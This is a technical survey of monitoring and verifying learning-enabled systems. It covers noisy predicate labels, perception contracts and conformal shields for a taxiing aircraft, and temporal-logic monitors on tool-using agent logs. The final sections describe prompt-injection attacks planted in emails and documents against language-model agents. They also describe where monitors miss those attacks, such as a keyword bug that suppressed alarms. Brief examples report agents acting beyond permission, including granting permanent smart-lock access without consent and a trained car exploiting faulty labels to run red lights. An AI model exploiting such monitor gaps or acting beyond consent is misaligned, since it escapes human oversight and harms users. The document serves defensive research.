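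In a simulated driving task, the two thresholds gave these results per frame:

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is at the goal | Best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Car is at the goal | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car is near the obstacle | Best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Car is near the obstacle | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Kapoor and colleagues recommend the conformal threshold for safety, because a missed event is often worse than a false alarm. That holds for the obstacle, although the choice of threshold made little difference there in this test. For the goal, a false alarm is the more dangerous error. If the predicate becomes true too early, a rule that the car must eventually reach the goal passes on a run that never got there. The conformal threshold made such errors more common. An engineer could instead apply the same method to "not at the goal".

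The approach also worked on some real robots. On five recorded manipulation tasks, embedding predicates had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model with two billion parameters. They got the order of events right in every task but one, where the encoder gave similar embeddings to different phases.

However, the "true" labels in that test came from the gripper's position signal. The robot counted as holding something when the signal exceeded 0.5, and as having released it when the signal later fell below 0.15. If the gripper closed on nothing, the reference label would be wrong too. The scores therefore measure agreement with another sensor, which is weaker than agreement with what a person would see.

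### Training an agent on noisy labels

Label errors can also shape an agent's behaviour if the agent learns from the labels. Reward machines track an agent's progress through a task as a small set of states, moving between them when labelled events occur. *Reward Machines* (2020) listed noisy labelling functions as an open problem, and some recent work on temporal goals, such as *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), still assumes that the agent has correct labels.

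Li and colleagues simulated a car that has to fetch a package and return home, with a penalty at the end if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. One version of the agent always accepted the likelier label for the light. The light is red less than half the time, so after reversing through, this agent always concluded that it had broken no rule. It learned to reverse through the junction, even on red, because this was faster.

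A second version kept a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and it waited for green. But it failed on a kitchen-cleaning task because it treated each step's estimate as independent. Every chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. After ten steps outside the kitchen door, the agent's estimate that a chore was done had risen to 98%, so it had no reason to go in.

A third version avoided both mistakes. Its network estimated progress directly from the whole history, so it could learn which errors occurred together. This version performed about as well as an agent with true labels in all four environments. In the three larger ones, the network first learned from 2,000 labelled runs per environment, and in the driving and kitchen tasks it then kept learning from the agent's own runs. All the agents received true rewards during training.

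Noise also disrupts methods that learn from counterexamples. Earlier systems for learning a reward machine revised it whenever a run contradicted it. With noisy labels, a contradiction may be a sensor error, so revising the machine every time would fit it to the errors. Prob-IRM, the system in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, revises the machine only when the average mismatch over many runs exceeds a threshold. It can then mistake a rare but genuine event for noise, so it also generates training examples from the previous machine to keep what that machine had learned. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine.

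Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always receives error-free information about when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the learner tolerates bad labels because it also has a reliable signal. A company training its paying agent would need a similar signal, such as an accountant's later finding on which payments were wrong.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A system can also get every decision right with predicates that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car trained only on whether to stop or go, without separate labels for pedestrians and lights, and with a built-in rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network can satisfy the rule on every training image with a *red_light* predicate that is true of both red lights and pedestrians, and a *pedestrian* predicate that is never true.

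This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. More data of the same kind won't remove it, and neither training accuracy nor ordinary test accuracy will reveal it.

The harm appears when the rule changes. Suppose the car may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road:

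| Scene | Labels under the shortcut | Normal rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | *red_light* | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | *red_light* | Stops, correctly | Goes, and hits the pedestrian |
| Neither | None | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

The shortcut also undermines verification. A tool could prove that the car always stops when *pedestrian* is true, because *pedestrian* is never true. Counting how often the predicate is true would reveal that the proof is vacuous, but would not detect a network that had swapped the two names, since both predicates would then be true about as often as expected.

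The shortcut exists because the normal rule treats the two concepts identically. Training on emergency scenes too would remove the shortcut, because a car that confused the concepts would make visible mistakes there. Marconato and colleagues review this and other remedies, including changes to the rules and to the training objective. The direct remedy is to label the concepts, but labelling is expensive, and they consider finding an effective method without that expense an open problem.

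For the paying agent, a similar shortcut could arise if a company trained the labelling function only on which payments its accountants had blocked. Accountants block payments to unknown payees and payments of the wrong amount. If *wrong_amount* came to cover both, the labels would appear correct until the company decided to tolerate small differences in amount and the agent began paying unknown payees.

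### A test procedure

The remedy for all these failures starts with examples whose true labels come from somewhere other than the labelling function. A test can go as follows:

1. **Decide what settles each predicate.** For the aircraft's position, this could be a survey instrument beside the taxiway. For *known_payee*, it is the bank's records. For "suspicious invoice", several people should label the same invoices independently. If they disagree on one in ten, the definition needs work before anyone measures the classifier.
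2. **Collect positive and negative examples for each predicate.** Rare events need deliberate collection. The examples should come from many separate runs, since a thousand frames from one sunny afternoon are close to one example. If 300 independent examples contain no error, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
3. **Measure the two kinds of error separately.** Which one is dangerous depends on the predicate's place in the formula. The table below shows this for the known-payee rule.
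4. **Test whole runs.** Multiplying error rates per step requires independence, so it is safer to run the monitor on complete harmless runs and record its benign firing rate, the share of them on which it reports a violation. If 59 independent harmless runs produce no alarm, that rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.
5. **Repeat the test under changed conditions.** For the aircraft, these could include rain, night and another airport, and for the paying agent, new suppliers and invoices in other languages. Each condition needs its own result, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them.

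| Predicate | Wrongly labelled true | Wrongly labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| *transfer(p)*, the trigger | False alarm | Missed violation |
| *known_payee(p)*, the condition | Missed violation | False alarm |

The tests should also include runs by the agent that the company will deploy, because training may have led it to situations where the labels are wrong, as it did with the reversing car. A new version of the agent therefore needs a new test, even if the labelling function hasn't changed.

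Attacks need different treatment, because an attacker will repeat whatever works. If one of 200 planted lines makes a stranger's account "known", the error rate on the test set is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds that line can use it every time. Testers should treat any successful attack as a fault to fix. One possible fix is to take *known_payee* only from the bank's records.

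## Carrying perception error into the guarantee

The airport needs to know the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but tests on labelled images measure only how often the aircraft's network misjudges its position. That probability is hard to derive from the error rate because the system is a loop. The true position determines the camera image, the network estimates the position from the image, the controller turns the estimate into a steering command, and the command changes the position. A 2-metre error may be harmless in the middle of the taxiway but serious at its edge.

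Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain that existing tools can cope with the controller and the aircraft's motion, but that the camera and the network make the problem far harder. Most methods therefore replace the camera and the network with a simpler relation between true positions and the estimates that can result from them. These are the main choices for the taxiing aircraft:

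| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | The aircraft never leaves the taxiway | Every estimate stays within a stated error limit |
| Assumption generation | The aircraft stays on the taxiway while a monitor accepts the network's outputs | Nothing |
| Confusion matrix | The probability of leaving the taxiway | Measured error rates also hold in use |
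| Interval model | An upper limit on that probability, with a stated confidence | Images in use resemble the test images |
| Conformal shield | Lower risk in tests, but no proven limit with a real camera | A set of possible positions contains the true one as often as it did in calibration |

Every method also needs a correct model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. Perception contracts, assumption generation and the confusion-matrix model of TaxiNet date from 2021 to 2023. Papers from 2025 added ways to account for variation within a group of positions, recheck a model in a new environment, and restrict the aircraft's actions when its position is uncertain.

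### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a limit on estimation errors that is strict enough to keep the whole system safe. Suppose that at each step the controller moves the aircraft towards the centre line by half the estimated distance, and that wind can push it up to 3 metres either way. If *x* is the true position, $\hat x$ the estimate and *w* the effect of the wind, the next position is:

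$$x' = x - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat x + w, \qquad |w| \le 3$$

To stay within 8 metres whatever the wind does, the aircraft needs $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat x| \le 5$. This gives the contract:

$$2x - 10 \;\le\; \hat x \;\le\; 2x + 10$$

| True distance from the centre line | Acceptable estimates | Largest acceptable underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −10 to 10 m | 10 m |
| 4 m | −2 to 18 m | 6 m |
| 8 m | 6 to 26 m | 2 m |

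If the aircraft starts within 8 metres of the centre line and every estimate meets the contract, it stays within that distance. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 2 metres, which is much stricter than necessary near the centre line.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculate such limits automatically. They divide the possible states into regions and, in each one, fit a linear function that predicts the network's usual output from the true value. An optimisation program then finds the smallest deviation from that output that would make the controller leave the safe set, so any smaller deviation is acceptable. Measuring from the usual output accounts for a steady bias. In the example above, if the network normally overestimates by 1 metre near the edge, its output can fall 3 metres below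 its usual value there instead of 2.

In simulations of a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of crops, more than 90% of the networks' outputs met the limits in some parts of the state space, but the outputs matched the limits poorly in others. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as the probability that the system is safe, because they sampled test conditions uniformly and a real vehicle may encounter some conditions far more often than others.

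In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) learn more flexible contracts. They start from images with known true positions and check that the controller stays safe when it uses the network's position estimates. A learning algorithm proposes a logical formula that accepts all these pairs of true and estimated positions. A verifier then looks for any other pair that the formula accepts but that would lead the controller out of the safe set. If it finds one, the algorithm has to propose a new formula that excludes it.

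The verifier can prove that the finished contract is strict enough, but nobody can prove that the network meets it, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which position. Astorga and colleagues recommend extensive testing instead. Testing against the contract can reveal more than checking whether the vehicle stayed on the road. For example, a car may stay on a dry road despite a large estimation error, but a test against the contract can still reveal that the same error would be dangerous on a wet one.

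Checking a contract requires the aircraft's true position, so a contract isn't much use as a monitor on a normal taxiway, but it can help decide where the aircraft may operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the network's estimates fit a safe contract. Researchers have used this procedure to find lighting levels and sun angles suitable for automated landing.

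### Assumption generation

A contract covers each estimate separately, but safety may depend on the order of estimates. Suppose the controller turns left whenever the network estimates that the aircraft is right of the centre line. If the aircraft starts out pointing straight ahead, one "right" estimate is safe, but two in a row make it turn too far.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive such conditions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* and apply the method to an aircraft case study. They leave the network out of the analysis and at first allow any estimate at any position, then calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the system safe. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption, which accepts the output sequences of every network that would satisfy the safety rule, and no others.

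Engineers can use the assumption as a requirement when they train a network, or run it as a monitor that stops the aircraft before it acts on a forbidden sequence. The monitor receives only the estimates, but it can work without the true position because the estimates determine the steering commands, and the commands and the starting position determine where the aircraft should be. If wind makes the motion uncertain, several true positions may fit the same estimates. The monitor has to reject a sequence that would be unsafe from even one of those positions, so it may stop the aircraft often.

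This method gives a non-probabilistic guarantee and needs no test images, but it ignores evidence that the network is usually right. An assumption can be correct even if few networks could satisfy it, so engineers also need to know how often a real network would violate it.

### Confusion-matrix models

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. For an aircraft at the edge of the taxiway, one row might read "centre" 10%, "edge" 88% and "off" 2%. Păsăreanu and colleagues built their model of TaxiNet by using such percentages as the probabilities of moving from a true position to an estimate. Combined with the controller and the aircraft's motion, they give a model from which a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway:

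$$P_{=?}\bigl(\Diamond\,(|\mathit{cte}| > 8)\bigr)$$

Unlike a contract, this calculation tolerates occasional large errors, provided they are rare enough.

The model draws each estimate independently, so it can't represent glare that lasts for many frames. If the network misreads 10% of images from the edge and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway, the model gives a risk of 0.1³, or 0.1%, but with lasting glare the real risk can be close to 10%. Adding *glare* to the state would reduce this error, but engineers would need a separate row of measurements for each lighting condition.

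The percentages are also estimates from a limited number of images. The TaxiNet model used confidence intervals to account for this, but it did not account for differences between positions that share a row. An average error rate for the whole edge band may be too low for an aircraft that stays near the band's outer limit.

### Interval models and the size of the cells

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for both problems. They model a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle, and divide the distance to the obstacle into cells. For each cell, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the network detects the obstacle. They then widen the interval by an estimate of how much the detection probability varies within the cell:

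$$[\,p_{\text{low}} - \delta,\;\; p_{\text{high}} + \delta\,], \qquad \delta = \max_{x \in \text{cell}} \mathit{LR}(x) - \min_{x \in \text{cell}} \mathit{LR}(x)$$

Here *LR* is a smooth curve, fitted to all the data by logistic regression, that estimates the detection probability at distance *x*. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, the kind Bacci and Parker used for a network's choice of action. A model checker calculates the best and worst outcomes that the intervals allow.

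The size of the cells affects the two sources of uncertainty in opposite ways. In one simulation by Cleaveland and colleagues, the probability of detection falls with distance *x* in metres:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(x-35)/10}}$$

Suppose engineers have 1,000 test images spread evenly over 50 metres. For a cell centred on 35 metres, where the network detects the obstacle half the time, the uncertainty in percentage points would be:

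| Width of cell | Images in cell | From limited data (95% interval) | From variation within the cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 | ±7.1 | ±24.5 | ±31.6 |
| 5 m | 100 | ±10.2 | ±12.4 | ±22.6 |
| 2 m | 40 | ±16.2 | ±5.0 | ±21.2 |
| 1 m | 20 | ±22.8 | ±2.5 | ±25.3 |

Cells of about 2 metres give the narrowest interval here. With ten times as many images, smaller cells would be best. But smaller cells also produce more intervals, any of which might miss the true value. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval needs 99% confidence if there are five cells and 99.9% if there are fifty. The higher confidence level makes every interval wider, especially in cells with little data.

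Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO11 object detector. They built the model from 181,000 detection results, recorded while the car approached the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second. They ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true collision probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

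The model's range contained the entire corresponding range for safety at every cell width Cleaveland and colleagues tried. Without the allowance for variation within cells, this held only for small cells. A model that used the measured percentages without intervals never contained the true value. Because the system was clearly unsafe, the experiment tests whether the method gives valid limits, which it did. The method's proof assumes that δ is at least as large as the real variation within each cell. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests but do not prove it in general.

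### A guarantee for a new environment

An interval model built at one airport may be wrong at another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check this before deployment. They first build an interval model from data in the original environment and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of a safe run that the model allows. The result is a probability inside another probability:

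$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\bigl[\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner probability concerns runs of the aircraft, and the outer one concerns the data behind the model. If β is 0.1 and α is 0.05, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs are safe. In the remaining 5% of cases, the data were misleading and the true share of safe runs could be anything.

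For a new environment, they collect new images with known positions. In each state, a Bayesian calculation produces many candidate error distributions that are plausible given the new data. The share of candidates that fit inside the original intervals measures confidence that the old model still applies there. If that confidence for the whole model is 1 − γ, the guarantee becomes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{belief}}\bigl[\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\bigr] \ge 1-\gamma$$

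Suppose the old model guarantees that 90% of runs are safe, and engineers are 80% confident that it covers the new airport. The theorem gives no guarantee in the other 20% of cases, so the overall probability of a safe run is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Wider intervals would increase confidence that the model covers the new airport, but the model checker would then have to account for worse errors, so the guaranteed share of safe runs would fall.

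Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that must reach a target without hitting a barrier. The agent knows its own position but sees the target's position with noise. Depending on the starting point, the model guaranteed success in 69% to 84% of runs. In four fresh sets of runs in the original environment, every run succeeded, so the guarantee held but was lower than the observed success rate.

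The check for new environments perfectly separated those with large changes from the original. Confidence was between 65% and 78% for the four sets from the original environment, and zero in all ten environments with a large bias in the estimates, where the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they couldn't classify those environments conclusively, so the comparison doesn't show how the method responds to a slight change, such as a taxiway with fainter markings.

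The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it is the median over all states and the theorem requires the model to fit in every state at once. The old model may fit badly in almost half of the states, and the aircraft might have to pass through one of those. If the model fits each of ten states with 75% confidence and the calculations are independent, the confidence that it fits all ten is 5.6%. The median is useful as a warning sign, but it can't stand in for 1 − γ.

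Cell size mattered here too, partly because large cells also make the model of the agent's motion less precise. In a separate test, reducing the cell width from one unit to three-quarters of a unit raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 69.5%, but lowered the confidence that the model fitted from 46% to 31%. With half-unit cells, the guaranteed rate rose to 99.98%. This is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% in the main results for the same cell size, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

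### Conformal shielding

The methods so far predict what happens when the aircraft acts on a single estimate. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead make the network return a set of possible states. They choose the size of the set by conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set thresholds for predicates. On new images from the same conditions as the calibration data, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.

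The shield starts from a model in which the aircraft always knows its true state *s*. For each action *a*, a model checker calculates σ(*s*, *a*), the lowest probability of failure over the next few steps that the aircraft can achieve after taking *a*. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most λ:

$$\Delta(s) = \{\,a \mid \sigma(s,a) \le \lambda\,\}$$

When the network returns a set of states *C*, the shield allows only the actions that are acceptable in all of them:

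$$\hat\Delta(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Delta(s)$$

If the aircraft may be in the centre or slightly to the left, going straight may be acceptable in both states, so it doesn't matter which is true. The shield doesn't need a model of how the camera produces images. A similar rule for the paying agent would allow a transfer only if it was acceptable under every label the classifier could not rule out.

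Sometimes no action is acceptable in every state. In the taxiing model that Scarbro and colleagues publish, the aircraft carries out the chosen command 90% of the time, and each of the other two commands 5% of the time. Suppose it is far to the left of the taxiway and the network can't tell whether it is pointing left or right. The chance of failing at the next step, by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, is:

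| Command | If it is pointing left | If it is pointing right |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 95% | 5% |
| Turn left | 95% | 5% |
| Turn right | 10% | 90% |

With λ = 0.3, the shield allows only a right turn in the first state, and only going straight or turning left in the second. No action is allowed in both states, so the allowed set is empty. Scarbro and colleagues leave the response to the system's designers and suggest options such as taking another reading, stopping, alerting a person or going straight. Going straight is a poor choice here because it almost certainly fails if the aircraft is pointing left. Stopping is sensible on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight can't stop.

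### How the permitted risk adds up

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk for an aircraft with perfect perception. If the shield allows a risk of at most λ each time, the probability of failure within *n* steps is at most:

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

For λ = 0.01 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. The limit is this high because the shield allows a new 1% risk at every step. Keeping the limit at 1% over 50 steps would require a λ of about 0.0002. The strictest shield in the taxiing tests used λ = 0.1. Even with perfect perception, the formula would give a risk limit of 96% over 30 steps.

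The actual risk may be much lower than this limit, but no smaller limit holds for every system, because a system that fails with probability λ at each step, regardless of its actions, reaches it exactly. Looking further ahead when calculating σ doesn't improve the limit, although it may make a particular aircraft safer.

Besides perfect perception and a correct model of motion, the proof assumes that the shield allows at least one action in the starting state and that the aircraft can never get stuck. The last condition is hard to meet, and Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which a shielded controller is almost certain to get stuck even though it always knows its true state. Some earlier shields avoided this by always allowing the safest available action, but they could not limit the total risk because that action may still be very dangerous.

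With a real camera, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a more modest guarantee: with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action carries a risk of at most λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. They have not proved this, or any limit on the risk of a whole run. Even if each set contained the true state 95% of the time, all the sets in a run of 30 independent steps would do so only 21% of the time.

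### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulator, using a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They placed the robot at random on a taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images. The network had to recognise 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. They tried coverage levels (1 − α) of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3.

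They measured how often the network returned each set of states on test images, and put these frequencies into a model of the shielded robot. A model checker calculated the probability that the robot would fail, get stuck or complete up to 30 steps. For comparison, they modelled a robot that relied on the network's single best estimate and used the shield designed for perfect perception, and this robot could never get stuck.

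Returning sets of states generally made failure less likely. Increasing the coverage level reduced failures further but produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. The conformal shield completed runs more often than the comparison robot at 95% coverage, but less often at 99% and 99.5%, where it was very likely to get stuck. Part of its lower failure rate at those two levels came from runs that ended before the robot could fail.

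A smaller λ also made the robot more cautious. At 95% coverage, this reduced failures and only slightly increased the chance of getting stuck. Of the three coverage levels tested, 95% was the most useful for finishing a run, even though 99.5% sounds safer. However, these results are calculations from a model with measured error frequencies, so they depend on the same assumptions as other confusion-matrix models. The model doesn't represent faults that last for several steps, such as glare.

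### When calibration data come from the wrong states

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on software that controls physical systems. They treat "no distribution shift", the assumption that data in use resemble the data used to build the model, as a condition for applying a proof to the real system. They also found that papers often describe their assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely.

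The data can change because the surroundings look different, as at a new airport or in rain. They can also change, as they did for the reversing car, because the controller takes the aircraft to different positions. This second change matters particularly for conformal prediction, because its coverage is an average over all the calibration images. Suppose 90% of those images come from the centre of the taxiway:

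| Position | Coverage | Share of calibration images | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Edge | 59% | 10% | 50% |
| **Average coverage** | | **95%** | **79%** |

With the same network and taxiway, the sets now miss the true state 21% of the time instead of 5%. The misses are concentrated at the edge, where a wrong action is most dangerous.

The shield itself can cause such a change, because it alters the aircraft's actions and therefore where the aircraft goes. This is why Scarbro and colleagues could not prove their guarantee for a single action. They suggest running the shielded system in simulation, recalibrating on the states it visits, and repeating. Each recalibration changes the sets, which changes the shield's decisions and the states the aircraft visits next. It is still an open question whether this process converges and, if it does, whether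 it would support the guarantee.

Another option is to calibrate each state separately, so that coverage no longer depends on how often the aircraft visits that state. This needs far more data. The taxiing experiment had 825 calibration images, or about 55 per state. For 99.5% coverage, conformal prediction needs at least 199 images per state. With fewer, it can meet the target only by returning every possible state, and the shield would then probably allow no actions.

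Models with a separate error rate for each cell have a similar advantage. The braking model worked at 20 metres per second with data collected at 6, because detection depended mainly on distance and the slow runs covered the relevant distances. But the images within each cell still have to be representative. If most images from the "edge" band show an aircraft 4 to 5 metres out, the measured error rate may be wrong for an aircraft that spends its time at 7 metres. Smaller cells reduce this problem too, if each has enough images.

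Ordinary runs of the complete system will produce few images from the states a good shield avoids, so engineers also need to put the aircraft in those states deliberately.

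## How much detail a tool-using agent's record needs

The aircraft's monitor has to estimate a position from images, whereas the software around a tool-using agent can record every call exactly. But the record may leave out facts that a rule needs. Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by checking coarse and detailed rules on the same recorded runs, without running an agent.

Most of their runs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language-model agents do office tasks and some of the emails and documents they read contain planted instructions. The main results use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and cover 123 harmless runs and 6,680 attacked ones. Of the attacks, 1,931 succeeded.

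### From tool calls to typed events

A short program sorts each tool call into a type by looking for keywords in the tool's name. Calls that only read data produce no event. The program writes the other typed events to a log, and MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, checks the log. Five general rules each require an earlier approval for one type of action:

| Type of action | Typical keywords |
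|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock |
| Committing money | transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload |
| Operating or configuring a device | set, adjust, execute |

For destructive actions, the rule is:

$$\Box\,\forall a\,\bigl(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

One recorded chain from STAC, a collection of multi-step attacks, has the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Its log contains only an approval followed by a destructive action, so the rule holds. In another chain, the agent exports data without approval, and MonPoly reports a violation. At this level, the log omits the calls' arguments, so one approval covers every later action in the chain, whatever the user approved.

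The five rules together fired on 70.1% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and 29.3% of its harmless runs. They also fired on the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC chains, but STAC has no harmless runs on which to measure false alarms. The AgentDojo rates varied widely by kind of work. On travel bookings, the rules detected only 16.5% of successful attacks. On banking tasks, they detected 97.4% but also fired on 19 of 24 harmless runs, because banking tasks require moving money.

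### Adding the payee's history

Kekatos and colleagues then compared a coarse and a detailed version of a single rule. For banking, the detailed version is the known-payee rule, while the coarse version uses only the type of action and in practice fires on every transfer. They made the same comparison for "workspace" tasks, which involve email and calendars. The detailed workspace rule fires only if the recipient of an email never appeared in a directory field, such as a contact or a meeting participant.

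| Tasks | What the rule uses | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Action type | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | Payee's history | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace | Action type | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace | Recipient's history | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The harmless samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals for the two banking rates run from 27% to 63% and from 12% to 43%, and the workspace improvement amounts to two runs. GPT-4o's banking improvement also looks unusually large. Across 22 models, the payee rule lowered the benign firing rate for 20 and left it unchanged for two, with a median reduction of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The payee rule fires only where the coarse rule does, so the rate could not have risen for any model, and the size of the reduction is more informative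 than its consistent direction.

The payee rule detected 403 of the 576 successful banking attacks, 53 fewer than the coarse rule. In some of those 53 runs, the coarse rule may not have caught the attack itself. A run counts as detected if the rule fires anywhere in it, so an alarm about a legitimate bill counts even if the attack did something else.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 banking runs, and ten of them contain a successful attack. At these rates, the coarse rule would flag about 8 attacks and 436 harmless runs. The payee rule would flag 7 attacks and 238 harmless runs, which almost halves the number of flagged runs but misses one more attack. It would still produce 34 false alarms for each attack it catches, far too many for a shield that blocks payments without asking anyone.

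Refining one rule helps less when other coarse rules remain. On banking and workspace runs together, putting both detailed rules into the set of five reduced the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm from 40.8% to 32.4%. Detection fell only slightly, from 80.6% to 79.6%. The remaining coarse rules still fired on many of the same runs, so users might notice little difference until somebody refines those too.

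### Missing approvals and times

AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so "approved earlier" is false at every step and each general rule forbids its type of action. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts without any temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues also could not test more precise approval rules, such as one that ties an approval to a particular payment. They found no timestamps, so they could not test time limits.

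A better program for reading the records would not find the missing approvals. In every AgentDojo run, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user has no turn in which to approve what the agent proposes. STAC's users have later turns, but the agent rarely asks for approval before the harmful step. A search of the users' messages found explicit permission in 39 of 483 chains, and only three of those permissions came before the harmful step.

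For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. τ-bench's policies tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing stored data, and its users send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a log of tool calls alone would contain no approvals. τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would make that measurement possible.

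Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test time limits. One rule allows an export only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation when the export came 48 hours after consent. This shows that the logic can express such rules, but invented logs can't show how often real agents act on stale consent.

They propose that every event should have twelve fields. The rules below illustrate what each group of fields would make checkable for the paying agent:

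| Fields | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The approval is less than a day old |
| Actor, tool, action | Only the paying agent sends money |
| Object, recipient | The payment matches an invoice from that payee |
| Approval identifier | Each approval covers one payment |
| Session identifier | The payee was known before this session |
| State before, state after | The balance falls by exactly the approved amount |
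| Source, trust domain | The payee's details come from the bank |

The last row is important because a predicate read from the record is only as trustworthy as the source of the entry.

Kekatos and colleagues say the fields take little effort to record, since the surrounding software has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That is plausible for the time and the tool's name, but recording an account's state before and after each payment may require extra queries, and it stores sensitive data. An approval field also stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything.

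### Sorting tools by their names

Mistakes in the labelling function, the program that assigns types, affect every rule. An early version used the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", to identify approvals. The tool name `invite_user_to_slack` contains "ack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

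After the corrections, the program chose the same main type as a person for 47 of 54 tools. Kekatos and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the mapping:

| Mapping from tools to types | AgentDojo attacks detected | Harmless runs with an alarm | STAC chains detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, corrected by hand labels | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
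| Keywords, ignoring tools that match several types | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

More accurate labels made the rules worse at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work. With keywords alone, the rules fired 2.4 times as often on successful attacks as on harmless runs, but with the hand labels they fired only 1.8 times as often. The hand labels caught more of the risky actions, but harmless runs contain many of those too. At this level of detail, the rules themselves cause most of the false alarms, so better labels can't remove them.

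### Harm in the meaning of text

An email with sound medical advice and one with dangerous advice can produce the same typed event, so rules about types, recipients and order can't separate them. About 29% of STAC's cases likewise depend on text or the agent's judgement of it. The problem is more common in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, because many of its harms are privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The five general rules fired on 23.6% of R-Judge's unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

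Some of the missed harms are visible in a tool call's arguments. In one record, a home agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. None of the five rules flags this, but a rule that checks how long the access lasts and requires earlier consent for permanent access does.

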